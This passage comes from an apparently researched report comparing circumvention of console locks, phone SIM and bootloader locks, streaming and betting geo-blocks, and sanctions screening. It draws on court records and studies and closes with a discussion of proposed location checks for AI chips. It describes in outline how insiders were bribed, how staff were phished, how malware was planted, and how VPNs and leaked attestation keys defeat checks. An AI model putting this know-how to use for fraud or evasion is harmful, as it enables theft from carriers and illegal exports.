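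The third explanation is that pirates did not need the Xbox One because most of its games were also available on PC, where they were easier to copy and often looked better. Several Hacker News commenters thought this was the main reason. But copied PC games were no use to an owner without a gaming PC, and some of the console's best-known titles, such as *Halo 5*, never came to PC. Microsoft also did not adopt a policy of releasing its own new games on both platforms until 2016, the year the developer mode appeared, so any later drop in hackers' interest could have come from either change. Another commenter rejected both explanations and wrote, without offering evidence, that the people who had broken the Xbox 360 badly wanted to break its successor and "were just outgunned".

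A record of failed attempts would be the best evidence of why the Xbox One held for twelve years. If experienced groups had spent years on it before 2016 without success, the main reason would be its engineering. If they had hardly tried, we could learn little about the strength of its protection from how long it lasted. Hackers rarely publish their failures, so the best substitute would be interviews with the people who broke the Xbox 360, or an archive of their forums showing whether work on the Xbox One fell off after March 2016.

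Knowing what buyers offered for a way into the console would also help, since the higher the offers, the stronger the evidence that an unbroken lock is secure. Microsoft announced rewards of up to $20,000 in January 2020, according to the Microsoft Security Response Center, but they were for flaws in the Xbox network and services. They don't show what a break of the console's boot ROM was worth to anyone.

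Nintendo's Switch 2 may provide a clearer comparison. It has popular games that no other machine plays, and Nintendo offers owners no developer mode, so neither of the other explanations for the Xbox One's long resistance applies. Hacker News commenters report that its security processors run in matched pairs, so a glitch in one causes a detectable mismatch with the other. If the Switch 2 goes unhacked for a decade, good engineering is probably enough on its own. An early break would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that hackers had a stronger motive or that Nintendo and Nvidia had made a mistake that Microsoft avoided.

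## SIM locks, bootloader locks and the unlocking trade

Prices for phone unlocking have been public for more than twenty years, whereas nobody outside the trade knows what a method of hacking the Xbox One was worth to buyers. A phone with a SIM lock works only with the carrier that sold it. Carriers use the lock to protect the money they lend customers, who often pay for a phone in instalments or get it cheaply in return for a long contract. The lock also works across borders, so a phone tied to AT&T will not accept a SIM card from a carrier in Lagos or Shanghai. A separate bootloader lock limits which operating system the phone can run. As phones became harder to break into, the people selling unlocks turned to the carriers' staff and records.

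### How a SIM lock works

A SIM card holds a subscriber number of up to 15 digits. The first three digits identify a country and the next two or three a network, so 310 410 is AT&T in the United States and 234 15 is Vodafone in Britain. When a locked phone starts, its modem (the processor that handles the radio) compares these digits with a stored list. If the network is not on the list, the phone can make only emergency calls.

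The same check can enforce a regional restriction. In 2013 Samsung began selling phones in Europe that buyers had to activate with a SIM card from the region of sale. Once activated, the phones accepted cards from anywhere.

Owners of older phones removed the SIM lock by entering a code that matched the phone's IMEI, its 15-digit serial number. Some manufacturers, including Nokia, calculated the code from the IMEI with a secret formula. Once hobbyists extracted the formula, websites gave out codes for every phone that used it, making this a class break. Manufacturers switched to random codes and kept them in databases that carriers could consult, so an unlocker now needed someone with access to the database.

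Apple replaced the unlock code with a record, kept on its servers, of which networks each iPhone may use. The phone receives a signed copy of that permission when its owner activates it. To unlock a phone, the carrier has Apple change the record, and the phone downloads the new permission the next time it contacts the server.

Early iPhones had flaws that let people avoid the record. In August 2007 George Hotz, then 17, who later published a PlayStation 3 key, unlocked the original iPhone by soldering wires to it and reprogramming its modem. He traded the phone for a sports car and three new iPhones. Other hackers soon released free programs that needed no soldering, but Apple kept fixing the flaws, and by about 2012 such programs rarely worked on the newest iPhones.

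### From the repair shop to the carrier

One unlocking product that still works on the phone itself is the SIM interposer, a paper-thin circuit that sits between the SIM card and the phone. It sends the modem data that satisfies the lock, while the real card communicates with the network. Interposers cost a few dollars and require no permission, so they suit phones that a carrier would refuse to unlock. But the phone remains locked, and a software update can stop the interposer from working until the seller finds another method.

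A customer who wants a permanent unlock gives the phone's IMEI to a repair shop or a website. The shop usually cannot unlock the phone itself, so it sends the number to a wholesaler, who combines it with others. The list is then passed on until it reaches someone who can get the carrier's record changed.

*United States of America v. Richard Forrest Sherman* (Pico, 2022), a criminal complaint by a Secret Service agent, traces one unlocking request through a chain of intermediaries. On 16 June 2019 a Texas dealer emailed a list of phone identification numbers (IMEIs) to a company claiming to be in the Cayman Islands. The next day someone calling himself Mark Cooper forwarded the list to an address posing as a support desk, which sent it to the carrier as a spreadsheet. The carrier returned the list of unlocked phones on 19 June, and a week later the dealer paid $52,361.01 to a company owned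 by Richard Sherman, a former account manager at the carrier.

The carrier, which the complaint does not name, normally checked each unlock request. For example, the customer had to have paid off the phone and used it on the network for at least 40 days. But the carrier exempted one large technology company and its affiliates from these checks. According to the complaint, Sherman set up accounts for a fake affiliate before he left in 2014, and had them copied from a real affiliate's account so that they inherited the exemption.

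Carrier employees became suspicious that December and took their questions to a colleague who, the complaint alleges, also worked for one of Sherman's companies. He forwarded the questions to "Mark Cooper" and assured another employee that the affiliate was genuine. The scheme ran until August 2020, when the carrier received a tip. Sherman later pleaded guilty to conspiracy, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee of Telecommunications Company Admits to Wire Fraud Conspiracy*.

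### Bribes at AT&T

The largest known case began in the summer of 2012, when Muhammad Fahd, a Pakistani citizen using the name Frank Zhang, contacted an AT&T employee on Facebook. The employee worked at a call centre in Bothell, Washington, where support staff could unlock phones for eligible customers through an internal program called Torch, according to eWeek. Fahd offered him money to unlock phones for ineligible customers and to recruit colleagues. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Fraudster Sentenced to Prison for Long Running Phone Unlocking Scheme* describes how Fahd had the employees set up fake businesses with bank accounts and write invoices for work they never did, so that the bribes looked like ordinary income.

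At first Fahd sent batches of IMEIs and the employees unlocked the phones by hand. In the spring of 2013 AT&T introduced a new unlocking system that made this harder. Fahd hired a software developer and paid employees to install the developer's malware on AT&T's computers. The first version recorded passwords and details of the network. A later version let Fahd unlock phones remotely from Pakistan, using AT&T's software and its employees' credentials.

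AT&T found malware around October 2013 and later sued three former employees. According to GeekWire, the lawsuit accused one of them, Marc Sapatin, of telling a colleague that she could earn $2,000 every two weeks by clicking a link that installed the malware. The Record's *Man who bribed AT&T employees to install malware on the company's network* reports that AT&T's engineers had noticed an unusual number of unlocks coming from Bothell. But according to the Associated Press's *Bothell workers helped Pakistani in $200 million phone fraud*, Fahd was still paying insiders in 2017, after AT&T had detected the first scheme and dismissed two of the workers.

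AT&T eventually counted 1,900,033 phones unlocked by Fahd's group, an average of about 1,000 a day over the five years in which he paid bribes. Police in Hong Kong arrested him in February 2018, and he pleaded guilty in 2020. In September 2021 a judge in Seattle sentenced him to 12 years in prison and ordered him to repay $200,620,698. Sapatin received 18 months, and two other employees received probation.

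### Stolen passwords at T-Mobile

Argishti Khudaverdyan unlocked phones from T-Mobile and other carriers from August 2014 to June 2019, and did not need to bribe anyone for access. For the first half of 2017 he co-owned a T-Mobile shop in the Eagle Rock district of Los Angeles. T-Mobile ended his contract that June because of suspicious computer activity and his links to unauthorised unlocking, but he continued unlocking phones for two more years.

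Khudaverdyan sent T-Mobile employees emails that looked like company messages and led them to enter their passwords on a page he controlled. He also deceived the company's IT help desk. He and others stole the credentials of more than 50 employees, according to the IRS's *Former mobile phone store owner sentenced to 10 years in federal prison* (2022). Prosecutors alleged that his group then logged in over the Wi-Fi in T-Mobile's shops, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Owners of T-Mobile Retail Store Arrested on Federal Charges*. He advertised his unlocks as "official", and phones could not distinguish them from authorized ones because they came from T-Mobile's system.

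Khudaverdyan also used the stolen credentials to remove phones from the list carriers use to block lost and stolen phones from their networks, so that buyers could activate them again. A jury convicted him of 14 felonies in August 2022, and a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison and ordered him to pay $28,473,535 in restitution. His business partner, Alen Gharehbagloo, pleaded guilty.

### Loss per phone and the price of an unlock

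Dividing each carrier's loss by the number of phones gives very different results.

| Scheme | Phones | Loss | Loss per phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes at AT&T | 1,900,033 | $201,497,431 | $106 |
| Stolen credentials at T-Mobile | "hundreds of thousands" | $28,473,535 (restitution) | about $28 to $142 |
| Fake affiliate, December 2017 to August 2020 | 315,429 requests | $4,426,595 | $14 |

The T-Mobile range is based on an assumed 200,000 to one million phones, because the court announcements give no exact number. The fake affiliate's total comes from a preliminary analysis in the complaint.

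The losses vary because carriers lose money on a phone only when its buyer stops paying. AT&T's figure covers unpaid instalments but not lost service contracts. Some of the 1.9 million customers probably kept paying, since a traveller who wants to use a foreign SIM card has no reason to default. The average loss on a phone whose buyer did default was therefore probably more than $106. The fake affiliate's figure is low probably because few of its customers defaulted or because many of the phones had small balances left.

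Swift Unlocks, the website that sold Fahd's unlocks, charged $10 to $50, according to GeekWire, so AT&T lost two to eleven times what a customer paid. Fahd paid three employees a total of $922,000, according to the Associated Press, or about 49 cents a phone. The Record puts the bribes above $1 million, which would make it about 53 cents or a little more. Unlocking an AT&T phone therefore cost roughly half a dollar plus a share of the cost of the malware, compared with Microsoft's $600 target for the Xbox One.

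How the resale price was divided is less clear. Prosecutors traced at least $5.3 million to Fahd, or $2.79 a phone, though they had limited records. At $10 each, 1.9 million unlocks would have brought in $19 million. Either resellers kept most of the money or prosecutors never found it.

### Unlocking law

In the United States, the DMCA could apply to SIM locks as well as to disc encryption, because a SIM lock is software that protects other software. The Librarian of Congress exempted phone unlocking in 2006 and 2010, but in 2012 declined to extend the exemption to phones bought after January 2013. More than 114,000 people signed a petition in protest, and in August 2014 Congress restored the exemption through the Unlocking Consumer Choice and Wireless Competition Act. The Act also let owners ask someone else, such as a repair shop, to unlock their phones.

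The Act did not require carriers to unlock devices, so it helped most with phones that owners could unlock themselves. It helped much less with iPhones, whose lock depends on a record that the owner has no right to alter.

Boing Boing's *DOJ indicts man for paying AT&T employees to help him unlock millions* (2019) blames the black market on the Act's exceptions, which it says let phone companies refuse to unlock phones for customers still under contract. Fahd began recruiting two years before the Act, so the dates do not fit. But the article is right that some customers had innocent reasons to want an unlock, such as using a cheaper carrier while paying off the phone, and no legal way to get one.

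American carriers largely set their own rules through a voluntary code from CTIA, their trade association. Under the code, they unlock a contract phone once the customer has paid for it, and a prepaid phone no later than a year after activation. Verizon had a stricter obligation because the radio spectrum it bought in 2008 came with a Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ban on locking. In 2019 the FCC let Verizon lock phones for 60 days to deter fraud, and in 2021 it made the same limit a condition of Verizon's purchase of TracFone, a prepaid carrier.

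In July 2024 the FCC proposed a 60-day limit on phone locks for every carrier. On 12 January 2026, under a new chairman, Brendan Carr, it waived Verizon's unlocking obligation, which it said had given criminals a reason to steal that carrier's phones (FCC, 2026). Verizon now has to follow only the voluntary code for phones activated from 13 January, according to BGR's *Verizon Just Made Unlocking Your iPhone Or Android Phone Way Harder*. The 2024 proposal was still pending when the FCC granted the waiver, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants Verizon's Request for Unlocking Waiver* (2026).

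Verizon's evidence was its own figures. Jacobs reports in *FCC kills Verizon's 60-day phone unlocking rule after massive fraud spike* that the company estimated it had lost 784,703 phones to fraud in 2023 and said fraud had risen 55% after the 60-day limit reached TracFone. A short lock helps a thief who obtains a phone with a false identity, since he can wait two months and sell it abroad at full price. But the estimate covers all phones lost to fraud, including those that criminals would have taken under a longer lock. AT&T was never subject to the 60-day limit, and its longer locks created the demand for unlocking that Fahd met.

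SpaceX, which was considering its own phone service, began lobbying for unlocking rules in June, according to Techdirt's *phone unlocking* page. The page also links to a report of a proposed 180-day limit. Republican senators have backed the FCC's effort to set one standard for all carriers, according to Law360's *GOP Sens. Back FCC Cellphone 'Unlocking' Rules*.

Canada and Britain went further and banned locked sales. Since December 2017 Canadian carriers have had to sell phones unlocked and unlock older ones for free, which ended a business in unlocking fees worth C$37.7 million in 2016. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, banned the sale of locked phones from December 2021. It had found that more than a third of people who decided against switching carriers gave unlocking as a reason. Carriers in both countries still sell phones on credit, but they rely on credit checks and debt collection instead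 of locks. In early 2018 the Canadian carrier Bell began keeping phones locked until the moment of sale, saying that thefts from its shops had increased. Such a lock makes stolen stock harder to sell and does not restrict customers.

### Bootloader locks

The bootloader is the program that loads a phone's operating system. A locked bootloader accepts only a system that the manufacturer has signed. Some owners want to replace the manufacturer's system because it no longer gets updates or is filled with unwanted apps. Removing the SIM lock lets a phone work with other carriers but does not unlock the bootloader.

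Many Android manufacturers used to provide a way to unlock the bootloader. Unlocking erased the phone's contents, so a thief could not install new software to read the owner's data. Google still allows unlocking on the Pixel phones it sells directly, but other manufacturers have withdrawn or restricted it.

- **Huawei** gave codes to owners who applied on its website until July 2018, when it ended the service, saying that replacement software caused problems for users.
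- **Xiaomi** began requiring permission in 2016, after resellers had been installing malware on phones before selling them. Owners had to link the phone to an account and wait, often for a week. From late 2023 its new HyperOS software brought stricter conditions. In China, applicants needed a high rank in Xiaomi's online community, and since January 2025 an account has been able to unlock only one phone a year.
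- **Samsung** had long sold phones in North America with bootloaders that owners could not unlock. Elsewhere it allowed unlocking, but doing so blew a microscopic fuse that permanently disabled its payment service. In 2025 its One UI 8 software removed the unlocking option in other countries as well.

Xiaomi's bootloader lock also came to separate the Chinese market from foreign ones. Traders had been buying its phones cheaply in China, installing the international software and exporting them. In 2018 Xiaomi made Chinese models reject the international software if the bootloader was locked, so exporters first needed permission from Xiaomi's servers to unlock each phone. The waiting period and account limits hindered traders with hundreds of phones much more than hobbyists with one.

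Paid services appeared wherever manufacturers closed the official route to unlocking. After Huawei stopped issuing codes, sellers offered them for tens of dollars, rarely saying where they came from. Others exploited flaws in particular chips, a method that worked only until Huawei changed the design. For Xiaomi phones, sellers offered to install software through accounts that the company had issued to authorised repair staff, so they relied, as Fahd had, on access given to someone else.

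Phones with unlocked bootloaders also became less useful because of checks on other companies' servers. A banking app can use Google's Play Integrity service to check whether a phone is in its original state. Security hardware in the phone signs a statement that includes whether the bootloader is locked, a form of remote attestation, and the bank's server can refuse a phone that fails. The owner can still install any software but may lose contactless payments and the banking app, much as the owner of a modified console may lose online play.

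Hobbyists first got around the check by making a new phone appear to be an older model without the security hardware. Google blocked much of this in 2025 by requiring signed statements from phones with recent versions of Android. Some owners then used signing keys that had leaked from manufacturers. Google could revoke a leaked key, but manufacturers had put each key into at least 100,000 phones so that apps could not use it to track a person. Revoking it therefore also cut off honest owners whose phones shared the key. Newer phones get their own short-lived certificates from Google's servers, so Google can stop trusting a single phone.

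### Why the trade turned to fraud

Phone carriers, unlike console makers, promise to unlock their devices for customers who qualify. Sony never offered to switch off the PlayStation's disc check, so no employee had the power to do it for a customer. A carrier has to unlock phones every day for people who have paid, so it needs a working method, rules about who qualifies, and thousands of employees or automated systems to apply them. Someone who gets past the rules receives the same unlock as an eligible customer, so the phone cannot detect the fraud.

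As phones became more secure, unlocking them through carrier employees became more attractive. A flaw in an iPhone's modem takes rare skill to find, works only until the next update, and may be worth more to a government agency than to people avoiding their instalments. A call-centre employee needs no technical skill, and his unlocks survive updates. Sherman's exemption suited the fraudsters even better, because the carrier processed whole spreadsheets without checking individual phones.

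Carriers could have limited the damage by making unlocks harder to approve in bulk or by having a second person confirm them, but either check would have delayed honest customers. Instead, they kept a record of every unlock. AT&T's engineers noticed the activity at Bothell through that record, and the company later used it to count the phones exactly. The record did not stop the losses, because AT&T did not reverse the unlocks as they happened and took years to reach the person behind them.

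A register of exported AI chips would also need a legitimate way to change an entry, because data centres sell, move and scrap their hardware. A smuggler who could get a chip marked as scrapped would not have to fake its reply to a location check, since nobody would expect a reply.

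## Streaming geo-blocks and online gambling checks

Geo-blocking means refusing an online service according to the user's apparent location. Streaming services and betting companies both do this, and must judge the location of a device that the customer controls. Users have got around Netflix's blocks for as long as it has used them, and the company has tolerated this. An American betting company whose blocks failed as often could lose its licence, so it asks customers for much more evidence of where they are.

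### Guessing a country from an address

Every connection to the internet has an IP address, a number the network uses to send replies to the right place. Regional registries allocate blocks of these numbers to internet providers and record who holds them. Companies such as MaxMind combine the registries' records with other clues, including the place codes that engineers put in the names of routers, and sell databases that list a location for each block. When someone opens Netflix, the service can look up the address and show the films it has licensed for that country.

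IP geolocation databases usually get the country of a home connection right, but they contain many errors. For years, MaxMind's database listed a farm in Kansas as the location of hundreds of millions of IP addresses that the company could trace only to the United States.

Even a correct entry gives only the location of the address, which may not be the viewer's. A proxy is a server that passes on traffic for someone else, and a virtual private network (VPN) does the same through an encrypted connection. If a viewer in Sydney connects through a VPN server in Chicago, Netflix receives the Chicago server's address and sends the film there, and the server forwards it to Sydney. The viewer does not have to break a digital lock or modify his device.

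### Netflix and the VPN sellers

Netflix blocks films by country because studios license them that way, as they did on DVD. In its early years abroad, the company did little to enforce those limits. The book chapter *The Proxy Wars* reports that VPN use was common in Mexico, Canada, New Zealand, France and Britain, and that Netflix "did not seem to mind having the extra paying customers".

In January 2016, a week after Netflix expanded to 190 countries, its vice president David Fullagar announced that within weeks people using proxies would be able to watch only the catalogue of the country they were in (*Evolving Proxy Detection as a Global Service*). He was confident that the change would not affect anyone else. By 29 February, Netflix appeared to have blocked every VPN (Kokalitcheva, 2016, *Netflix Is Now Successfully Blocking People From Bypassing Region Settings*). The next day, an internet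 provider complained to a mailing list of network engineers that Netflix had mistaken several large residential communities for a VPN (Stephens, 2016, *Netflix VPN Detection Issues*).

Netflix does not publish its detection methods, but a VPN server is fairly easy to spot. Its address usually belongs to a data centre rather than a home, and hundreds of accounts may connect from it on the same evening. A streaming service can then block the whole range of addresses around it. The VPN seller's simplest response is to buy a new range, which works for a few days or weeks, according to SpeedGuide.

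Some sellers evaded blocks for longer with residential proxies, which make traffic look like an ordinary household's by passing it through addresses that providers such as AT&T and Comcast assign to homes. Some proxy companies pay people to share their connections, and others put the sharing software inside free apps whose users may not notice it.

TechRadar's *Netflix blocks residential IP addresses during its latest VPN crackdown* reported that Netflix began blocking residential IP addresses too in August 2021, and that people who had never used a VPN found films missing. Internet providers move addresses between customers and sometimes put many homes behind one address, so a family can end up with an address that a proxy seller has been using.

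WeVPN, a VPN seller, said the blocks had affected hundreds of thousands of legitimate subscribers. The news site TorrentFreak could not verify the number, according to Slashdot's *Netflix Intensifies 'VPN Ban' and Targets Residential IP-Addresses Too*. The number is plausible, since Netflix had about 209 million subscribers that summer and wrongly blocking one in a thousand would have affected 209,000. Two other VPN companies, CyberGhost and Private Internet Access, said they had got around the blocks within a day. Netflix said it was working to restore access for people it had blocked by mistake, and its help pages still warn that it may misidentify a customer's country.

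### VPN use after the British age checks

From 25 July 2025, the Online Safety Act required services that allow pornography and certain other harmful material to check that their users in the United Kingdom are adults, which gave people there a new reason to appear to be in another country. A site that checks only British visitors will let in a British user without a check if the user's VPN server is abroad. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026), a study of European age checks, found that almost none of the adult sites it examined tried to detect VPNs.

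VPN use rose at once, but estimates differ on how much of the increase lasted. Ofcom, the British regulator, first relied on figures from a data company called Apptopia, according to its *Monitoring of VPN usage under the Online Safety Act*. The UK government's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* reports that these figures showed daily users of VPN apps doubling to about 1.5 million and then falling to 900,000 by November. In July 2026, Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* replaced them with estimates from another company, Similarweb, of 1.2 million daily users before the checks and a sustained 2.2 million afterwards. The lasting increase is therefore about 20% on Apptopia's figures and more than 80% on Similarweb's.

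App figures do not show why people use VPNs. In March 2026, a quarter of British children aged 11 to 17 told Ofcom's researchers that they had used one in the previous six months. Only 5% said they had used one to reach age-restricted material or features, though some children may not have admitted it.

Estimated daily visits to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third after the checks began. Ofcom cautions that some people may still be visiting, because its data miss anyone already connected to a VPN when the visit started.

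### Timing signals to 2,269 proxies

A VPN server's advertised location may also be false. Zachary Weinberg, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, discovered this while studying censorship, according to *As Advertised?* (Tkacik, 2018). When he tried to open a gambling site through a server supposedly in Saudi Arabia, the official notice that gambling is prohibited never appeared, and the server turned out to be in Germany.

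*How to Catch when Proxies Lie* (Weinberg, Cho and colleagues, 2018) tested 2,269 servers from seven VPN companies, which together claimed to cover 222 countries and territories. One company advertised servers in North Korea and Vatican City.

The team measured distance by timing signals, as a chip ping would, but used many landmarks. Each landmark gives a circle that must contain the server, so the server is where all the circles overlap. A server within 500 kilometres of Bourges in France, 500 of Cromer in England and 800 of Randers in Denmark is roughly in Belgium. The landmarks belonged to RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of computers for measuring the internet. The team timed signals to three landmarks on each continent to find the right continent, and then to 25 more chosen at random on that continent.

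About 90% of the servers ignored pings, so the team sent signals from a computer in Frankfurt through each server to a landmark and back. That time includes the journey between Frankfurt and the server. To remove it, the Frankfurt computer also sent a signal through the server to itself, which covers that journey twice:

server-to-landmark time = total time − ½ × time from Frankfurt to itself through the server

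Suppose the total is 50 milliseconds and a signal takes 60 to travel from Frankfurt to the server and back. The trip between Frankfurt and the server accounts for 30 milliseconds of the total, which leaves 20 for the trip between the server and the landmark. At 200 kilometres per millisecond, the server and the landmark are at most 200 × 20 / 2 = 2,000 kilometres apart.

These circles are often too large to be useful, because real traffic takes detours and waits in queues. So the team also drew a smaller circle for each landmark, based on the fastest traffic the landmark had recently recorded. For one landmark, that speed was 93.5 kilometres a millisecond, which cut the radius by more than half. A smaller circle can be wrong if the network was congested when the landmark recorded its speeds, so the team discarded any that were inconsistent with the larger circles.

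To measure the error, the team recruited 190 people who reported where their computers were. The basic method predicted an area that contained the true location for 90% of the computers. More elaborate methods, which also estimated the minimum distance a signal had travelled, missed about half or more. After the team added the step that discards bad circles, the method missed none. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team had found the problem using the same 190 computers. The team also hadn't yet measured how much error the indirect timing through proxies adds.

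| Result | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In the advertised country | 989 | 44% |
| Possibly in the advertised country | 642 | 28% |
| Not in the advertised country | 638 | 28% |

The paper's summary rounds the last group up to a third. Of those 638 servers, 401 were not on the advertised continent. Many of the misplaced servers were in countries where hosting is cheap and reliable, such as Germany, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic.

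Five commercial location databases mostly agreed with the VPN companies' claims about where their servers were. For one company, the timings supported at most 61% of the advertised locations, while the databases agreed with 91% to 99%. Weinberg and colleagues suspected that VPN companies were influencing the databases, but had no proof. These errors help customers who only want another country's films. If Netflix uses a database that places a Prague server in Brazil, they get the Brazilian catalogue.

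A streaming service could time signals to its own customers. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) describes Client Presence Verification, in which three servers time signals to a customer's browser to check whether he is inside the triangle they form. The technique does not rely on his IP address, and it can reject a false location without discovering the true one. But home computers are hard to time accurately. In Weinberg's tests, some browsers on Windows added delays that depended more on the browser than on the distance. A service using this technique would probably turn away many honest viewers.

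### Bets that must stay inside a state

American betting companies accept that cost because the law gives them little choice. The Wire Act of 1961 makes it a crime for a betting business to take sports bets across state lines. A 2006 law on internet gambling exempts bets that stay within one state, but only if the state requires checks designed to keep out minors and people outside the state. Licensed gambling sites opened in New Jersey, Nevada and Delaware in 2013, and many states licensed online sports betting after the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban in 2018.

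An IP address is too crude to show which state a customer is in. A phone company may connect a customer in New Jersey to the internet through equipment in another state. Betting companies therefore combine the address with satellite positioning and the identities of nearby mobile masts and Wi-Fi networks, whose positions are in commercial databases. A customer on a laptop usually has to install a program that collects these signals. Each reading has a margin of error, and a cautious company accepts a bet only if the whole margin lies inside the state. If a reading is accurate to 500 metres, such a company will refuse a customer 300 metres from the border.

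A customer could feed the app false location readings, so the software also inspects the device. GLI-33, a technical standard for sports betting that many states draw on, calls for it to check for fake-location apps, remote-control programs, signs of tampering and known VPN addresses. It should also check whether one account has placed bets from two places too far apart for the customer to have travelled between them in the time between the bets. Someone who wants to bet from Texas through a computer in New Jersey has to hide the remote connection as well as their address.

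Regulators have published little about how often these checks fail. In January 2015, after New Jersey's first full year of online gambling, its gaming regulator reported no major infractions or systemic failures. But the state later confiscated about $90,000 from a Californian who had used a VPN to gamble on a New Jersey site in 2014, so at least one person got past the checks that year. New Jersey also fined the betting company DraftKings $150,000 after a customer in Florida had someone in New Jersey place bets for him. A location check cannot catch this, because the device placing the bets is in New Jersey.

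### Who pays for a leak

A viewer in Sydney pays Netflix whether he watches the Australian catalogue or the American one, and he may cancel if a block stops him. When he watches the American one, the loss falls on the companies that own or bought the Australian rights. In Morrow (2016), *Netflix VPN detection*, a network engineer guessed that studios required Netflix to make a good-faith effort at blocking. Netflix's later behaviour fits that guess. Since 2020 it has let VPN users watch its own productions, most of which it can show anywhere, but has hidden titles it licenses from others.

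Every geo-block makes two kinds of mistake, and the company has to decide how many of each to accept. Let *p* be the chance that a customer is in the wrong place, *L* the company's cost if it lets in someone who is, and *m* its cost if it refuses someone who isn't. Refusing makes sense when

p × L > (1 − p) × m

which is the same as

p > m / (L + m)

If wrongly blocking a subscriber costs Netflix $100 in lost fees, and letting in a viewer from the wrong country costs it $5 in trouble with studios, Netflix should refuse only people who are more than 95% likely to be in the wrong country. If refusing an honest bet costs a betting company $5, and accepting an illegal one costs it $1,000 in expected fines and risk to its licence, the company should refuse anyone with more than a 0.5% chance of being outside the state. These dollar figures are invented, but real costs would have to be very different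 to make the two companies behave alike.

The betting company also has more power over its customers. It knows who they are and holds their money, so it can keep the winnings of someone it catches later. Its licensed competitors have to run similar checks, so an annoyed customer gains little by switching.

### GeoComply's case for tracking chips

GeoComply, a Canadian company that runs location checks for many American betting sites, wants Congress to require them for AI chips too. In February it published *The Chip Security Act* (2026) with the American Security Fund, an advocacy group. The company has a commercial interest in the outcome because it markets its location technology for betting, streaming and chips.

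The report gives no figures on how often GeoComply's betting checks fail. Even a perfect record would have limited relevance to chips, because GeoComply proposes to locate them with pings from several landmarks instead of the signals that locate a phone. The landmarks would also time signals to one another, so that an opponent could not secretly move one or take it over.

Repeated checks could detect what a single inspection would miss, such as chips being moved afterwards. GeoComply cites a report by The Information that the Chinese company DeepSeek used Nvidia chips that had passed inspection in data centres abroad before someone dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China. If chips were moved this way, a ping the month after the inspection should get either a slow reply or none.

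GeoComply says a chip cannot physically be made to appear closer to a landmark than it is. In their VPN study, Weinberg and colleagues warned that a proxy could reply early in a landmark's place, because it handles the signals in both directions and their test did not require a signed reply. A chip does sign its replies, so GeoComply's claim holds as long as the signing key stays secret. GeoComply calls the key "unextractable" but gives no evidence of how well the chip would resist an owner with laboratory equipment.

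A betting company can also refuse the bet, so the customer has to pass the check to place it. A smuggled chip, however, keeps working even if it never responds to a location check. Nvidia, like Netflix, is paid even when customers get around the restrictions, so it has little reason to look for missing chips unless the government penalises it for them.

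## Geographic blocks for sanctions compliance

American sanctions require software and cloud companies to refuse users in certain places. Like betting sites, these companies have to infer a customer's location from evidence the customer partly controls. American regulators are unlikely to punish a user in Tehran who gets past a block, but they may fine the company that served him, even if he deceived it.

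### Liability without intent

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces the sanctions. Some ban nearly all dealings with a place, such as Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Crimea. Others ban dealings with listed people and companies wherever they are, and with any business at least half owned by listed parties. The bans cover services as well as goods, so letting someone in Iran download an update or log in to a cloud program can be an illegal export. Foreign companies can break these rules too. The rules applied to SAP, a German company, because it delivered its software from servers in the United States.

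OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) explains that civil liability is strict, so a company may owe a penalty even if it had no reason to know it was breaking the rules. Criminal charges require proof that the company acted wilfully. In January 2025 the maximum civil penalty under the main sanctions law was $377,700 per violation.

OFAC usually settles for far less. Its starting figure depends on whether the company reported itself and whether its conduct was "egregious", which usually means wilful or reckless.

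| | Company reported itself | Company did not |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | Half the value of the transaction, up to a cap | A set amount based on that value |
| Egregious case | Half the legal maximum | The legal maximum |

OFAC then adjusts the penalty for what managers knew, how good the company's controls were and how the company responded. Under its *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* (2009), OFAC generally reduces the penalty by 25 to 40 percent for a company that cooperates but did not report itself.

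No rule requires a particular technology. In guidance for cryptocurrency companies, OFAC recommended blocking IP addresses in sanctioned countries and, as betting sites do, checking for VPNs and for users who log in from distant places within an implausibly short time. It also advised companies to use location data they had collected for other reasons. One company had logged users' IP addresses for security but never checked whether any were in a sanctioned country.

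### What the companies' own records showed

Several large settlements involved the same failure. The business software company SAP released programs and updates to users in Iran more than 20,000 times between 2010 and 2017, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *SAP Admits to Thousands of Illegal Exports of its Software Products*. Most went to 14 companies that SAP's sales partners knew were Iranian fronts. SAP's cloud subsidiaries also let about 2,360 people in Iran use their services.

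SAP's auditors warned in 2006, 2007, 2010 and 2014 that the company did not check the IP addresses of people downloading its software, according to OFAC (2021). The executive board heard of the problem in 2010. The American company that delivered the downloads could already screen them by country, but SAP did not start screening them until 2015. When SAP examined the IP data, it confirmed that people in Iran were downloading the software. Screening would not have solved the whole problem, because some managers knew that foreign buyers were supplying Iranian companies, and SAP staff once travelled to Iran to secure sales.

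In April 2021 SAP settled with OFAC, the Justice Department and the Commerce Department. OFAC set its penalty at $2,132,174, 62% above its starting point, after taking account of SAP's disregard of the warnings. SAP did not have to pay this sum separately because it was paying the larger sums of $5.14 million to Justice and $3.29 million to Commerce, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *SAP Resolves Allegations Of Export Control Law Violations* (2021). SAP also spent more than $27 million on better controls, over three times the penalties.

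In April 2023, Microsoft agreed to pay OFAC $2,980,265.86 over 1,339 apparent violations between 2012 and 2019, most involving sanctioned Russian customers or people in Crimea. Its main problem was identifying its customers. Resellers often did not tell Microsoft who the final customer was, according to OFAC (2023). Even when Microsoft had a customer's name, address and tax number, its screening system did not combine them across databases. The system also missed Cyrillic and Chinese versions of sanctioned names, though many customers had supplied their details in those scripts. After it rejected a subsidiary of Stroygazmontazh, a sanctioned oil and gas company, some employees in Russia deliberately evaded the screening by arranging orders for the subsidiary under a pseudonym.

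Amazon's sanctions screening software missed information that customers had typed into their orders, according to OFAC (2020). It did not flag an address in "Yalta, Krimea" because it recognised neither the city nor the spelling. It also accepted orders for Iranian embassies and, several hundred times, missed sanctioned people whose names and addresses were spelled correctly. The goods were worth only about $269,000, and Amazon paid half of that in July 2020 to settle the case.

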